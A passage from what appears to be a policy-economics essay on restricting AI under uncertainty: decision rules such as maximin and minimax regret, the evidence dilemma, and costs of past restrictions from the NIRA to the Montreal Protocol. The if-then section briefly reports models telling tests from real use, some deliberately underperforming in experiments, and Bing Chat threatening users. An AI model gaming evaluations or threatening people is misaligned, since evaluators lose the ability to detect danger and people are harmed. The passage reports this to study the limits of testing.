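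## Rules for deciding when the probability is unknown

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no published probability of extinction from AI deserves any trust, a government can't calculate Δp × L, so it can't tell whether a restriction passes the break-even test. It still has to decide whether reducing the risk of extinction is worth the restriction's cost. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing without probabilities, but these rules often lead to different decisions.

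### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) takes Knightian uncertainty to mean that people can list the possible outcomes but can't give them probabilities. If we know that an activity kills 1 person in 100,000, we can multiply that small risk by the loss. But suppose an urn holds 250 balls, some blue and some green, in proportions nobody will disclose. If drawing a blue ball wins $1,000 and drawing a green one costs $1,000, we don't know whether the risk of losing is small. Sunstein thinks the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is unknown in a similar way, and doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing between 10% and 60%.

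John Maynard Keynes made much the same distinction as Knight. He observed that people cope with uncertainty by assuming the future will resemble the present or by copying other people's judgement, and he trusted neither method. Both are common in the dispute about AI, where some people say AI will be harmless because earlier technologies were, and others rely on the median of an expert survey.

Some economists, including Milton Friedman, denied that Knightian uncertainty exists, arguing that every choice reveals the probabilities a person acts on. The same reasoning showed earlier that a government that rejects a restriction implicitly puts a limit on Δp. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but that doesn't make those probabilities well founded.

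Often the range of a probability is known even if its exact value isn't, and the range can be enough for a government to decide. Suppose experts estimate that a restriction costing 2% of GDP for ten years would lower the risk of extinction by between 0.2 and 2 percentage points. The restriction breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.17 points, so it is worthwhile anywhere in that range. If the range is 0.01 to 0.1 points, it is never worthwhile. But if the range is 0.01 to 2 points, it includes the break-even point and doesn't settle whether the restriction is worthwhile, and for AI the estimates of the risk itself run from nearly zero to 99%.

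### Strong and weak precaution

The precautionary principle comes from environmental law. Under a weak version, like the one in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A strong version forbids an activity until its proponents show that it is safe.

The weak version prevents a government from rejecting testing rules merely because nobody has proved that AI is dangerous. It gives little further help, because the government still needs some idea of Δp to decide which measures are cost-effective. The strong version would require developers to stop until someone could prove that a superintelligent system would be safe, which no one knows how to do.

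*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, classes AI among the threats whose existence scientists dispute. It argues that the precautionary principle could, in theory, require governments to regulate even these threats. Such a duty would not settle whether a government should require tests of AI systems or halt their development.

### Maximin

Under the maximin rule, we choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whom Sunstein quotes, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If we know nothing about the probabilities, B seems sensible. But if we knew that A's chance of bringing the bullet was only one in ten million, we might well prefer A.

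The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin reasonable in special circumstances, when three conditions hold together:

1. The chooser has no reliable probabilities.
2. The chooser cares very little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that nobody could accept.

Gardiner adds that the worst case has to be realistic. Extinction is clearly unacceptable, and the probabilities may be unreliable, but people care a great deal about what AI might bring beyond the minimum, such as cures for otherwise fatal diseases. Sunstein points out that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. When people do care little about the gains, the rule is almost trivial, since anyone would pay $1 to remove a possible catastrophe.

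Sunstein asks how much worse one option's worst case is than the other's, and how much we lose by avoiding it. Suppose a technology might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or net losses of $10 million. Maximin would ban it, which is absurd if society can easily bear the loss. Sunstein concludes that the rule makes most sense when one option has a far worse worst case than the other, both offer similar gains, and following the rule doesn't cause very large losses. If AI would transform medicine, a long halt to all advanced AI meets only the first condition. Limiting the most powerful general systems while leaving medical AI alone would come closer to meeting all three.

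His earlier article *Maximin* lists other situations in which the rule is attractive, including fat-tailed risks and worst cases so bad that an ordinary cost-benefit test would favour removing them. But a government needs some knowledge of the probabilities to recognize these situations.

Critics often say that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion, because a person who follows it would give up any gain to avoid a one-in-a-million disaster. Sunstein rejects this objection for cases of pure uncertainty, where nobody knows the probability of disaster. A better objection is that maximin would also apply to possible catastrophes other than AI. If there are 20 in total, a society that spends heavily to remove each one may have nothing left for dangers it knows are likely.

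### Minimax regret and a worked table

Minimax regret takes lost benefits into account. The regret of a choice is the difference between its result and the best result any option would have given in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2026) discuss both rules in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* as ways to decide when people can't form credible probabilities.

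The table compares three policies using made-up scores. Extinction scores 0, and a world with all the benefits of safe AI scores 100. The long halt always scores 40. The testing rules slightly reduce the benefits of AI and prevent extinction only if the tests catch the danger.

| Policy | AI is safe | AI is dangerous, tests catch it | AI is dangerous, tests miss it | Worst score | Largest regret |
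|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Testing rules | 95 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Long halt | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

Under maximin, the government chooses the long halt, because its worst score, 40, is higher than the worst score of any other option. Under minimax regret, it chooses testing rules. The halt's largest regret is 60, because people would have had 100 instead of 40 if AI was safe all along. The largest regret for testing rules is 40, which occurs when the tests miss the danger and a halt would have saved everyone. A government that looked only at the best case would choose no restriction.

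Another old suggestion, the principle of insufficient reason, is to treat all possibilities as equally likely. The average scores are then 33 for no restriction, 62 for testing rules and 40 for the halt. Sunstein calls this principle essentially arbitrary. Here it implies a two-thirds chance that AI is dangerous only because two of the three columns describe dangerous AI.

The score of 40 for the halt implies that safe AI would make the world two and a half times as valuable. If the halt scored more than 50, minimax regret would favour it as well. In Jones's one-time-risk model with γ at 2, the future without AI is worth 71% as much as a future in which AI brings fast growth and halves mortality, and 95% as much if AI brings only growth. A score of 71 would make the halt's largest regret 29, compared with 71 for testing rules. Bostrom's lifespans of more than a thousand years would put the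 halt's score far below 50. A government can therefore apply minimax regret without probabilities, but it still has to judge how good AI would be.

It may also think that some possibilities deserve less weight than others. Dominitz and Manski propose giving each one a "degree of membership" between 0 and 1. Unlike probabilities, these weights don't have to add up to 1. Suppose the halt scores 71 and the other two possibilities have full weight. Minimax regret then favours the halt if the possibility that tests miss the danger has a weight of at least about 0.41, and testing rules if the weight is lower.

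The weights don't work well with maximin. Multiplying a good score by a small weight makes it low, so a possibility that hardly deserves attention can wrongly count as the worst case. Dominitz and Manski find that weighted maximin often fails basic tests of reasonableness, while weighted minimax regret always passes them.

The world may also match none of the three cases in the table. Dominitz and Manski suggest setting limits on how good or bad the results could be in an unlisted case. The limits have to be fairly narrow to be useful. If every policy might score anything from 0 to 100 in such a case, each has a possible regret of 100 and the rule can't distinguish between them.

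### Risks of ruin

In a 2014 paper on genetically modified crops, Nassim Taleb and four co-authors argued for a separate rule for risks of ruin, by which they meant irreversible harm that can spread through a whole system. They accepted ordinary risk management for local harm. Where ruin is possible, they wanted those who propose an activity to show with near-certainty that it is safe.

They worried partly that small risks add up. A technology with a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending humanity may look acceptable on its own, but a society that accepted 700 such technologies would have only about an even chance of surviving them all. They also argued, in a passage Sunstein quotes, that a lack of observed harm doesn't show that there is no hidden risk, because scientists' models cover only part of nature.

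The argument from repetition is a good reason to add up small risks of extinction instead of excusing them one by one. It less clearly justifies requiring near-certainty that each technology is safe. Sunstein observes that two standard examples in this debate, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look badly out of date, and that strict regulation of the crops might have deprived very poor people of cheap nutrition. Taleb could reply that years without a disaster prove little. But if no amount of safe use counts as evidence, supporters of a new technology may never meet their burden of proof.

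### When the halt is dangerous too

Precaution can also be an argument against restricting AI, although the discussion so far has treated a halt as safe, if costly. In an earlier example, a one-year delay to medicine that would prevent half of all deaths resulted in 31 million deaths. *Maximin* describes such possible "miracles" as a mirror image of worst cases, so someone who takes unlikely disasters seriously should also take unlikely cures seriously.

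A halt could also concentrate power. In his Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh warns that a government or company with superintelligence might gain such a large advantage that competition and political correction would stop working. A halt that exempted one country's military laboratories would make this more likely. If only careful developers obeyed the halt, a less careful one might take the lead and build the dangerous system anyway.

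Suppose this last outcome occurs in the case where tests would have missed the danger, so that the halt scores 0 there. All three policies now have a worst score of 0, so they tie under maximin. Minimax regret favours testing rules, whose largest regret falls to 5, while the halt's stays at 60. The next table shows how the choice changes.

| Rule | Halt always scores 40 | Halt always scores 71 | Halt scores 40, but 0 if tests would miss the danger |
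|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Long halt | Long halt | No answer |
| Minimax regret | Testing rules | Long halt | Testing rules |
| Equal probabilities | Testing rules | Long halt | Testing rules |
| Best case only | No restriction | No restriction | No restriction |

The strong precautionary principle also stops giving an answer, because nobody can prove that a halt is safe. If the halt's worst case were a permanent dictatorship with a score of 10, maximin would still favour the halt, since 10 is more than 0. Maximin ignores how likely the dictatorship is and how good the alternatives might be.

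### Keeping the choice open

Supporters of restriction reply that a government can later lift an unnecessary halt on AI, but nobody can undo extinction. Economists call the benefit of being able to choose later, with better information, option value. In a lecture, Leigh applies this idea to humanity's survival, which keeps every other choice available. Leigh argues that uncertainty is a reason to put more weight on prevention when a failure would be terminal, because there would be no chance to learn from it.

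Suppose a temporary halt lasts a few years, lowers the score by 2 points if AI development later resumes, and reveals which column of the original table is true. The government can then choose the best policy for that column, for a score of 98, 88 or 40. The worst score is the same as the long halt's, and the largest regret is only 2. As in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the gain comes from learning, so a halt that reveals nothing loses the 2 points without any benefit.

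The option-value argument for a halt is weaker when the halt itself causes irreversible losses. People may die waiting for a cure that the halt delays, and a country that loses its lead may not regain it. Governments also find it hard to abolish rules once officials and companies depend on them. Option value therefore gives much stronger support to a halt that ends on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, with safety research in the meantime, than to an indefinite halt.

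### The evidence dilemma

Critics of restriction also appeal to the value of waiting, but they want governments to delay the rules until there is better evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI may advance faster than scientists can study its risks, and if capabilities leap suddenly, a government that waited for strong evidence might be too late to act. The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), adds that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. It notes that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws typically take years.

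Neither edition settles how much evidence a government should wait for. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) addresses the same dilemma, which was already disputed in the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, and said regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's firm, argued that governments should not change existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems. Seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

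Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote all of these and argue that setting the standard too high makes evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on what went wrong after its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Casper and his coauthors therefore want the first rules to produce evidence by making developers more open about their systems.

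They also compare today's calls for evidence with the tobacco industry's. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". And they report that five of the Bommasani article's seventeen authors had industry affiliations that it didn't disclose. Those affiliations are a good reason to examine the article's argument carefully, but they don't refute it. The tobacco comparison is also limited, because researchers in 1965 could count smokers who had died of lung cancer, and there is no similar data on human extinction.

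The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bommasani and his coauthors also call for tests and incident reports, though Casper and colleagues complain that Bommasani's group gives regulators no particular role in them. There is a strong case for requiring companies to share information even under uncertainty, because such rules are cheap and easy to repeal. It is harder to decide what should happen if the information is alarming.

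### Rules that wait for a warning sign

One answer is an "if-then" commitment, in which a developer or government decides in advance what measure will follow if a particular warning sign appears. For example, if a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, the developer must restrict access to the model. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety plans in 2025, though the plans differ in which risks they cover and what the companies will do about them. Most such efforts remain voluntary.

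If no warning sign ever appears, people pay only for the tests. At 0.1% of GDP a year, the tests cost about $850 per person over ten years, compared with $17,000 for the restriction that costs 2%. A critic who expects AI to be safe should also expect the restriction never to take effect. Both sides can therefore accept such a rule without agreeing on a probability, as long as they agree on what counts as a warning.

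But in the original table, a rule like this is a form of testing, and it scores 0 if the tests miss the danger. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to think they might miss it. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and some have deliberately underperformed in experiments. Results before release don't reliably predict how a system will behave afterwards. Some rules apply only when training uses a certain amount of computing power, but developers can now instead improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers questions.

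A visible warning may not be enough either. OpenAI's staff had a warning before the attack on Hugging Face and let the evaluation continue. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a release for more tests risks losing customers to less cautious competitors, so it has a reason to interpret an ambiguous warning as harmless. A legally binding rule applied by someone outside the company would reduce this problem, but not the danger that no warning appears.

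A government could also treat an unclear test result as a warning. Several companies did something similar in 2025, when they released models with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those safeguards cost little. But if the response were a halt, and tests of superintelligent systems never gave clear results, the rule would have the same effect as the strong precautionary principle. Whether that is too cautious depends largely on whether people would see signs of danger from these systems while they could still act. Barnett and his colleagues expect that they would, while Yudkowsky and Soares doubt it.

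## What past restrictions and government-backed cartels cost

So far, the cost of restricting AI has been an assumption, either 2% of GDP a year or a delay to medicines not yet invented. Economists have estimated what some earlier restrictions cost and studied a US government attempt to organize most of the economy into cartels. None of these cases is very similar to AI, and several of the estimates are disputed, but they show how such costs arise and who bears them.

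### The National Industrial Recovery Act

In 1933, output per adult in the United States was 39% below its earlier trend. President Franklin Roosevelt blamed excessive competition, which he thought had reduced demand by driving down prices and wages. The National Industrial Recovery Act (NIRA), which Congress passed that June, suspended antitrust law for industries that adopted a "code of fair competition". Roosevelt approved a code only if the industry raised wages and accepted collective bargaining. In return, its firms could set minimum prices and limit production, working hours and investment in new plant. Some codes required firms to announce price cuts and wait before making them, which gave competitors time to talk them out of it. By 1934, codes covered more than 500 industries and nearly 80% of private employment outside farming.

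To estimate the damage, Cole and Ohanian (2004), in *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression*, simulated the economy with and without the cartels. In the competitive version, wages start low, firms hire, and output is nearly back to trend by 1936. In the cartel version, workers who already have jobs in the cartelized industries bargain for a share of the monopoly profits, so their wages rise and firms employ fewer people. Other industries shrink too, because their products are worth less when there are fewer cartel goods to use with them. Cole and Ohanian conclude that the policies account for about 60% of the gap between actual output and its trend.

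Their tables suggest a somewhat smaller share. In 1939, actual output was 27% below trend. Output was 1% below its normal level in the competitive model and 13% below in the cartel model, so the cartels account for 12 of the 27 points, or about 45%. A loss of 12% of GDP today would still be large, at about $10,000 a year for each American.

Most of the damage in the model comes from tying collusion to high wages. The next table gives the long-run loss of output compared with a competitive economy.

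| Chance that a cartelized industry avoids the high wages | A quarter of industries cartelized | Half of industries cartelized |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (collusion only) | 3% | 6–7% |
| 50% | 5–6% | 11% |
| 5% | 14–15% | 24–25% |

An agreement among AI developers would not force up wages across the economy, so the top row is the closer comparison. A loss of 3% of GDP for ten years costs each American $25,500, and the break-even risk reduction is about 0.26 percentage points. But this leaves out the main cost of a coordinated AI slowdown, which is that technology would improve more slowly. Cole and Ohanian take productivity from the historical data, so their estimate covers only the output that cartels cost the economy with the technology available at the time.

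### Objections to the model

Cole and Ohanian set union strength in their model so that cartel wages would settle 20% above normal, because manufacturing wages were roughly that far above trend in the late 1930s. They assume wages would have been near normal without Roosevelt's policies. If something else kept wages high, the model overstates the cartels' effect.

Eggertsson (2006), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raises a more fundamental objection in *Was the New Deal Contractionary?*. When Roosevelt took office, interest rates were close to zero and prices had been falling fast. People could earn a real return of 10–15% by holding cash, so hardly anyone wanted to invest. In Eggertsson's model, the cartels helped because they made people expect prices to rise, which lowered the real cost of borrowing. He also disputes that the recovery was weak. Output grew by 39%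 between 1933 and 1937, and by his estimate it would have reached its trend in 1938 without the recession of 1937–38. The disagreement is partly about the trend itself, since he puts 1929 output 10% above it, whereas Cole and Ohanian treat 1929 as normal.

Even if Eggertsson is right, his argument gives little support for a cartel today, because he says policies like these are counterproductive in ordinary times, when a central bank would respond to higher prices by raising interest rates. Ji (2021), in *The Effect of New Deal Policies Revisited*, doubts that they helped even in the 1930s. Ji points out that in models like Eggertsson's, the same policies can help or hurt depending on how strongly demand and supply respond to prices. Ji used data to test which case applied and found that the harmful one was highly probable.

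Many defenders of the New Deal do not defend the cartels. The economist Brad DeLong, in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee (2009), praised Roosevelt's monetary and fiscal policies but quoted John Maynard Keynes's view that the NIRA "probably impedes Recovery". The Levy Institute (2024) argues that the NIRA did not prolong the Depression and that public spending mattered far more, but agrees with Cole and Ohanian that vigorous antitrust enforcement is valuable.

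Neumann and Taylor, in *The Effect of Institutional Regime Change Within the New Deal*, studied employment, hours, wages, prices and output in 11 industries, looking for unexpected changes when the rules changed. They conclude that the NIRA slowed a recovery that had just begun. In June 1935, just after the Supreme Court struck the law down, manufacturing output was 6% lower than when Congress had passed it. Over the next 22 months, output rose by nearly 41%. The government was also stimulating the economy in those months, so the end of the cartels cannot explain the whole increase.

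That rebound counts against Cole and Ohanian's claim that collusion continued after the ruling. They have good evidence from the steel industry. Between June 1935 and May 1936, Interior Secretary Harold Ickes received identical bids from steel firms on 257 occasions, at prices 50% above those of foreign producers. He ordered German steel instead, but Roosevelt cancelled the contract under pressure from the steel firms' trade association and the steelworkers' union. The attorney general announced he would not prosecute. But if most industries had behaved like steel, output probably would not have risen so fast.

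Many of the cartels had begun to fail much earlier. Hausman (2021) writes in *Planning on the Potomac*, a review of a book by Taylor, that some industries, but far from all, used their codes to raise prices and restrict output, and that compliance declined after the winter of 1933–34. Taylor and Klein (2008), in *An Anatomy of a Cartel*, argue that firms obeyed at first because they overestimated the chance of punishment, including a consumer boycott of any firm that lost the government's Blue Eagle emblem. They stopped when they realized that little would happen to them. Taylor (2002), in *The Output Effects of Government Sponsored Cartels During the New Deal*, found that the cartels reduced manufacturing output while they lasted, although some theorists had suggested that cartels might expand it. An agreement to slow AI could likewise cost consumers something from the start, then lose its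 effect on risk as developers found out how rarely anyone caught cheats.

### Rising costs of nuclear power

Nuclear power is the usual example of a technology that regulation made too expensive. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, collected the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. American reactors begun around 1967 cost about $600 to $900 per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars. American reactors still under construction during the 1979 Three Mile Island accident cost $1,800 to $11,000 per kilowatt.

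Safety rules caused some of this increase, especially when regulators changed them during construction. But *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that indirect costs such as engineering and supervision caused 72% of the increase at American plants between 1976 and 1987. Workers also became less productive. Costs fell in South Korea, which also regulates nuclear safety but built standard designs repeatedly. Critics of the international comparison reply that its figures leave out interest during construction, the cost that long delays raise most. Nobody has cleanly separated the cost of the rules from the cost of poor management, and it may not be possible, because changing a rule halfway through a project also makes the project harder to manage.

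The larger loss may have come from nuclear plants that nobody built. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) estimates that nuclear power prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009 by replacing fossil fuels. A worldwide ban in 1971 would have eliminated that benefit. The estimate assumes that fossil fuels would otherwise have supplied all of that electricity, and it doesn't measure how many more plants would have been built under looser rules.

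### Japan after Fukushima

Japan provides a more direct measurement, because it switched off reactors it already had. Nuclear plants supplied about 30% of its electricity before March 2011, when a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Over the next 14 months, Japan shut down every reactor. Utilities burned imported fossil fuels instead and raised electricity prices by as much as 38% in some regions.

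After Japan shut down its nuclear plants following the Fukushima accident, electricity prices rose most in regions where the utility had relied most on nuclear power. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) uses these regional differences to estimate how much people in Japan's 21 largest cities cut their electricity use in response, and how many more of them died in very cold weather. It attributes about 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices, and puts deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima at 1,232. Radiation had killed nobody by then, though others have predicted about 130 later deaths from cancer.

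The 21 cities hold 28% of Japan's population. If the effect was the same elsewhere, the national total was about 4,600 deaths. In that case, on deaths alone, the shutdown was worthwhile only if it prevented nearly four more accidents as deadly as Fukushima within four years. The estimate leaves out deaths from burning more coal and gas, which would weaken the case for the shutdown, as well as the abandoned towns and cleanup costs of an accident, which would strengthen it.

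The main difficulty is separating the effect of prices from other things that happened at the time, such as the government's campaigns urging people to save electricity. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) finds that these campaigns increased deaths on extremely hot days because people used less air conditioning. Either way, the deaths came from the response to the shutdown, and the government could have prevented some of them by paying old people's heating bills. The cost of a restriction depends partly on what else the government does for the people affected.

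### Golden Rice

Scientists genetically engineered Golden Rice to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in countries where poor families eat little but rice. By 2014, no country had approved the crop for farmers. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimated what the delay had cost India.

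Wesseler and Zilberman used the idea of option value from the previous section. Because approval is hard to undo, a government should approve a crop only when the benefits exceed the costs by some margin. From India's continued delay, they calculated that its government must have believed the costs of approval were at least $199 million a year for a decade, a figure quoted in the magazine Reason. They estimated that India lost about 1.4 million years of life over the same period because of the delay.

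The $199 million is the smallest perceived cost that would make India's inaction rational, not a measurement of any harm from the rice. A government can also delay out of inertia or fear of protests. The $199 million works out to roughly $1,400 per year of life lost. At the American figure of $250,000, the loss would have been about $35 billion a year.

The dispute is mostly about whether delayed approval kept the rice from people. The Scientific American opinion piece *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* claimed that the rice was ready except for regulatory approval. But the first version contained little beta-carotene. Researchers published a much richer one only in 2005, and breeders later had trouble getting good yields from it. Assuming the losses were spread evenly over the decade from 2002, they fall from 1.4 million years of life to about 1 million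 if a usable crop existed only from 2005, and to about 300,000 if it existed only from 2010. Farmers would also have had to choose the new rice, and families to eat it. *Golden Rice: no progress to be seen. Do we still need it?* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2016) responded to such concerns but maintained that misguided regulation had caused the loss of millions of healthy years of life.

The Philippines did not approve Golden Rice for planting until 2021, and a court there revoked the permit in 2024. The exact toll of these restrictions is uncertain, but they clearly did harm. Restricting a useful technology can kill people nobody can identify, which makes their deaths easy to ignore. Halting medical AI would also have victims nobody could identify.

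### A pause that cost little

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, a technique that joins genes from different organisms. The letter asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that used the technique with tumour viruses or that might give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. Berg had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and nobody knew whether such a bacterium could spread cancer.

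Researchers appear to have complied with the halt. In February 1975, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace it with rules that matched precautions to the danger. Low-risk work needed only ordinary laboratory practice, while riskier work needed sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments stayed off limits. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made these principles binding on the scientists it funded. It began relaxing the rules within a few years, as experience suggested that most of the feared dangers were small.

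Nobody seems to have estimated what the pause cost in dollars, but the cost can't have been large. The pause lasted seven months and affected a few kinds of experiment in a young field. The first drug from the technology, human insulin, reached patients in 1982. Even if the pause delayed it by the full seven months, people with diabetes could use insulin from pigs and cattle in the meantime.

The rules that followed also hindered research. In 1978 they required the strictest containment for work with natural human genes, so a Harvard team took its insulin experiments to a military laboratory at Porton Down in England, where the experiments failed. The start-up Genentech made human insulin first, partly because it built its insulin gene from chemicals, a method the rules treated more leniently. James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, later regretted it as an overreaction. He may be right,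 but he was judging with knowledge that nobody had in 1974.

AI is a harder case than recombinant DNA. Most of the scientists at Asilomar worked in public institutions, and the NIH could cut off their grants. Berg wrote in 2008 that working in public institutions had let them raise the alarm freely, and that commercial interests would make a similar agreement more difficult. The scientists could also study the danger cheaply, for example by testing whether weakened bacteria survived in the gut.

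### A phase-out that paid for itself

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. Countries first agreed to halve production and later to end it. The EPA estimated in 1988 that the agreement would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Sunstein reproduces these figures in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007).

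The benefits build up over more than a century, so the total depends heavily on the discount rate and on how the EPA valued the lives of people not yet born. But the estimated benefits would have to be more than 150 times too high for the agreement to fail a cost-benefit test. A much more cautious Canadian government study from 1997 still estimated worldwide benefits of $459 billion, not counting the value of the cancer deaths prevented, and costs of $235 billion.

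The phase-out was cheap because chemical companies could make substitutes. Governments also had strong evidence, since British scientists had reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The agreement penalized countries that stayed out by banning trade in CFCs with them, and a fund later helped poorer countries pay for substitutes. The EPA estimated that the United States would have gained only about $1.4 trillion by making the same cuts alone, which is 40% of the benefit of joint cuts for the same cost. A country that restricts AI while others don't faces roughly the same problem, and it has no available substitute that would do everything a more capable AI system might do.

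### Bootleggers and Baptists

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, endorsed international limits in 1986. It was well placed to sell the substitutes, which were more expensive. This fits the pattern the economist Bruce Yandle described in his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*, the source of the story Andreessen applied to AI. Yandle's example was laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. The Baptists gave politicians a moral reason for the laws, and the bootleggers gained a day without legal competition.

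Yandle's more useful observation is that the moral campaigners usually care whether there is a law, while the businesses care how it works. In 1977, Congress effectively required new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air. Eastern coal companies and miners, whose coal was high in sulphur, wanted to stop power stations from switching to cleaner western coal. The law satisfied both groups and cost more than a simple limit on emissions would have.

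George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and shape it mainly for their own benefit.

A fixed compliance cost is the simplest way a restriction can favor large companies. Suppose tests and paperwork cost any AI developer $20 million a year. That is 40% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 million and 0.1% for one with sales of $20 billion. The large company may gain overall if the cost drives out competitors. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) measured a shift toward larger companies after the European Union's privacy law took effect in 2018. Within a week, websites were using 15% fewer outside technology vendors. They tended to drop the small ones, and concentration among vendors rose by 17%.

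Licences can keep competitors out altogether. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which American airlines could fly between states. Between 1950 and 1974, it received 79 applications from companies wanting to enter the business and granted none. Some NIRA codes had a similar effect because they limited investment in new plant, which a new firm needs to start.

Established firms can also write the safety standard themselves. In 1980, a private fire-safety association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its model code, which many American states and cities adopted as law. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting. The proposal to approve plastic pipes failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies said burning plastic gave off toxic fumes, which was a real question, but they relied on the recruited voters rather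 than persuading existing members. In 1988, the Supreme Court upheld an antitrust verdict against one of the companies.

### Telling capture from sincere regulation

Showing that established firms gain from a rule does not prove that the rule is unnecessary or was meant to help them. DuPont stood to profit from replacing CFCs, but the ozone layer still needed protecting. European privacy law helped large vendors, although lawmakers meant it to restrain companies like Google. A firm's motives are also weak evidence about whether the danger is real.

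The design of a rule is better evidence of its purpose. A rule meant to reduce danger should apply wherever the danger is and nowhere else. For AI, this might mean strict tests for the most powerful systems and none for a start-up with low-risk systems. A rule that required the same licence for both would be more suspicious, as would one that exempted powerful systems already on sale. We can also ask whether a rule's supporters would accept a cheaper one that was equally safe. The eastern coal interests would have opposed a plain limit on sulphur emissions, because power stations could have met it by buying western coal.

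If investors expect a rule to protect established firms from competition, those firms' share prices should rise when the government announces it, and the value of their smaller rivals should fall. Cole and Ohanian note that manufacturing profits rose faster than profits elsewhere after the NIRA. If the large firms' shares fall, they are probably making a real sacrifice, although that doesn't prove the rule works. A rise in their shares may not mean the rule protects them from competition, since a rule that prevented a disaster would raise the value of every company.

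The strongest evidence of whether industry has captured a rule comes later, from whether the danger falls and whether the rule changes when people learn more. Measurements of CFCs in the atmosphere showed that the Montreal Protocol was working, and the recombinant DNA rules became looser as the danger came to look smaller. AI regulators could commit in advance to similar reviews, with tests written by people who don't work for the developers. But if the danger is extinction, nobody can count the disasters a rule has prevented, so capture would be harder to detect than in these cases.

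### What carries over to AI

People remember restrictions that failed badly or worked very well, so these histories are not a random sample, and averaging their costs would not show what a typical restriction costs. They do suggest what makes a restriction expensive.

When a restriction slows growth, its total cost rises faster than its duration. Suppose a restriction on AI lowers growth by one percentage point a year. Output is about 1% lower in the first year, 2% lower in the second and 10% lower in the tenth. A two-year restriction costs 3% of a year's GDP while it lasts, or about $2,500 per American. A ten-year restriction costs 55%, or about $47,000, which is about 18 times as much. The reduction in extinction risk needed to break even rises from about 0.03 to 0.47 percentage points, before counting any losses after the restriction ends.

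The breadth of a restriction also affects its cost. The Asilomar scientists stopped a few experiments and let the rest of biology continue, whereas Japan lost nearly a third of its electricity supply. The Covid-19 closures were short but very broad, and cost nearly 4% of GDP. A limit on training the most powerful general AI systems would resemble the Asilomar pause only if other AI could still deliver most of the benefits. The limit could have very broad costs, despite looking narrow, if the best medical research needs those same general systems.

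Restrictions can also outlast the reasons for them. Steel firms kept fixing prices after the Supreme Court struck down the law that had allowed it. Ten years after the Fukushima accident, only nine of Japan's 54 reactors had restarted. The recombinant DNA rules loosened sooner, probably because the scientists who had asked for them also wanted to continue their work and could produce evidence that it was safe. AI companies would have the same motive to seek looser rules, unless the rules protected them from competitors.

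If a restriction on AI caused 4,600 deaths, as Japan's nuclear shutdown may have done, it would save as many lives as it took, in expectation, by lowering the risk of extinction by 0.00006 percentage points. The cases above don't show whether a particular restriction would lower the risk even that much, because none of them involved a risk of extinction.

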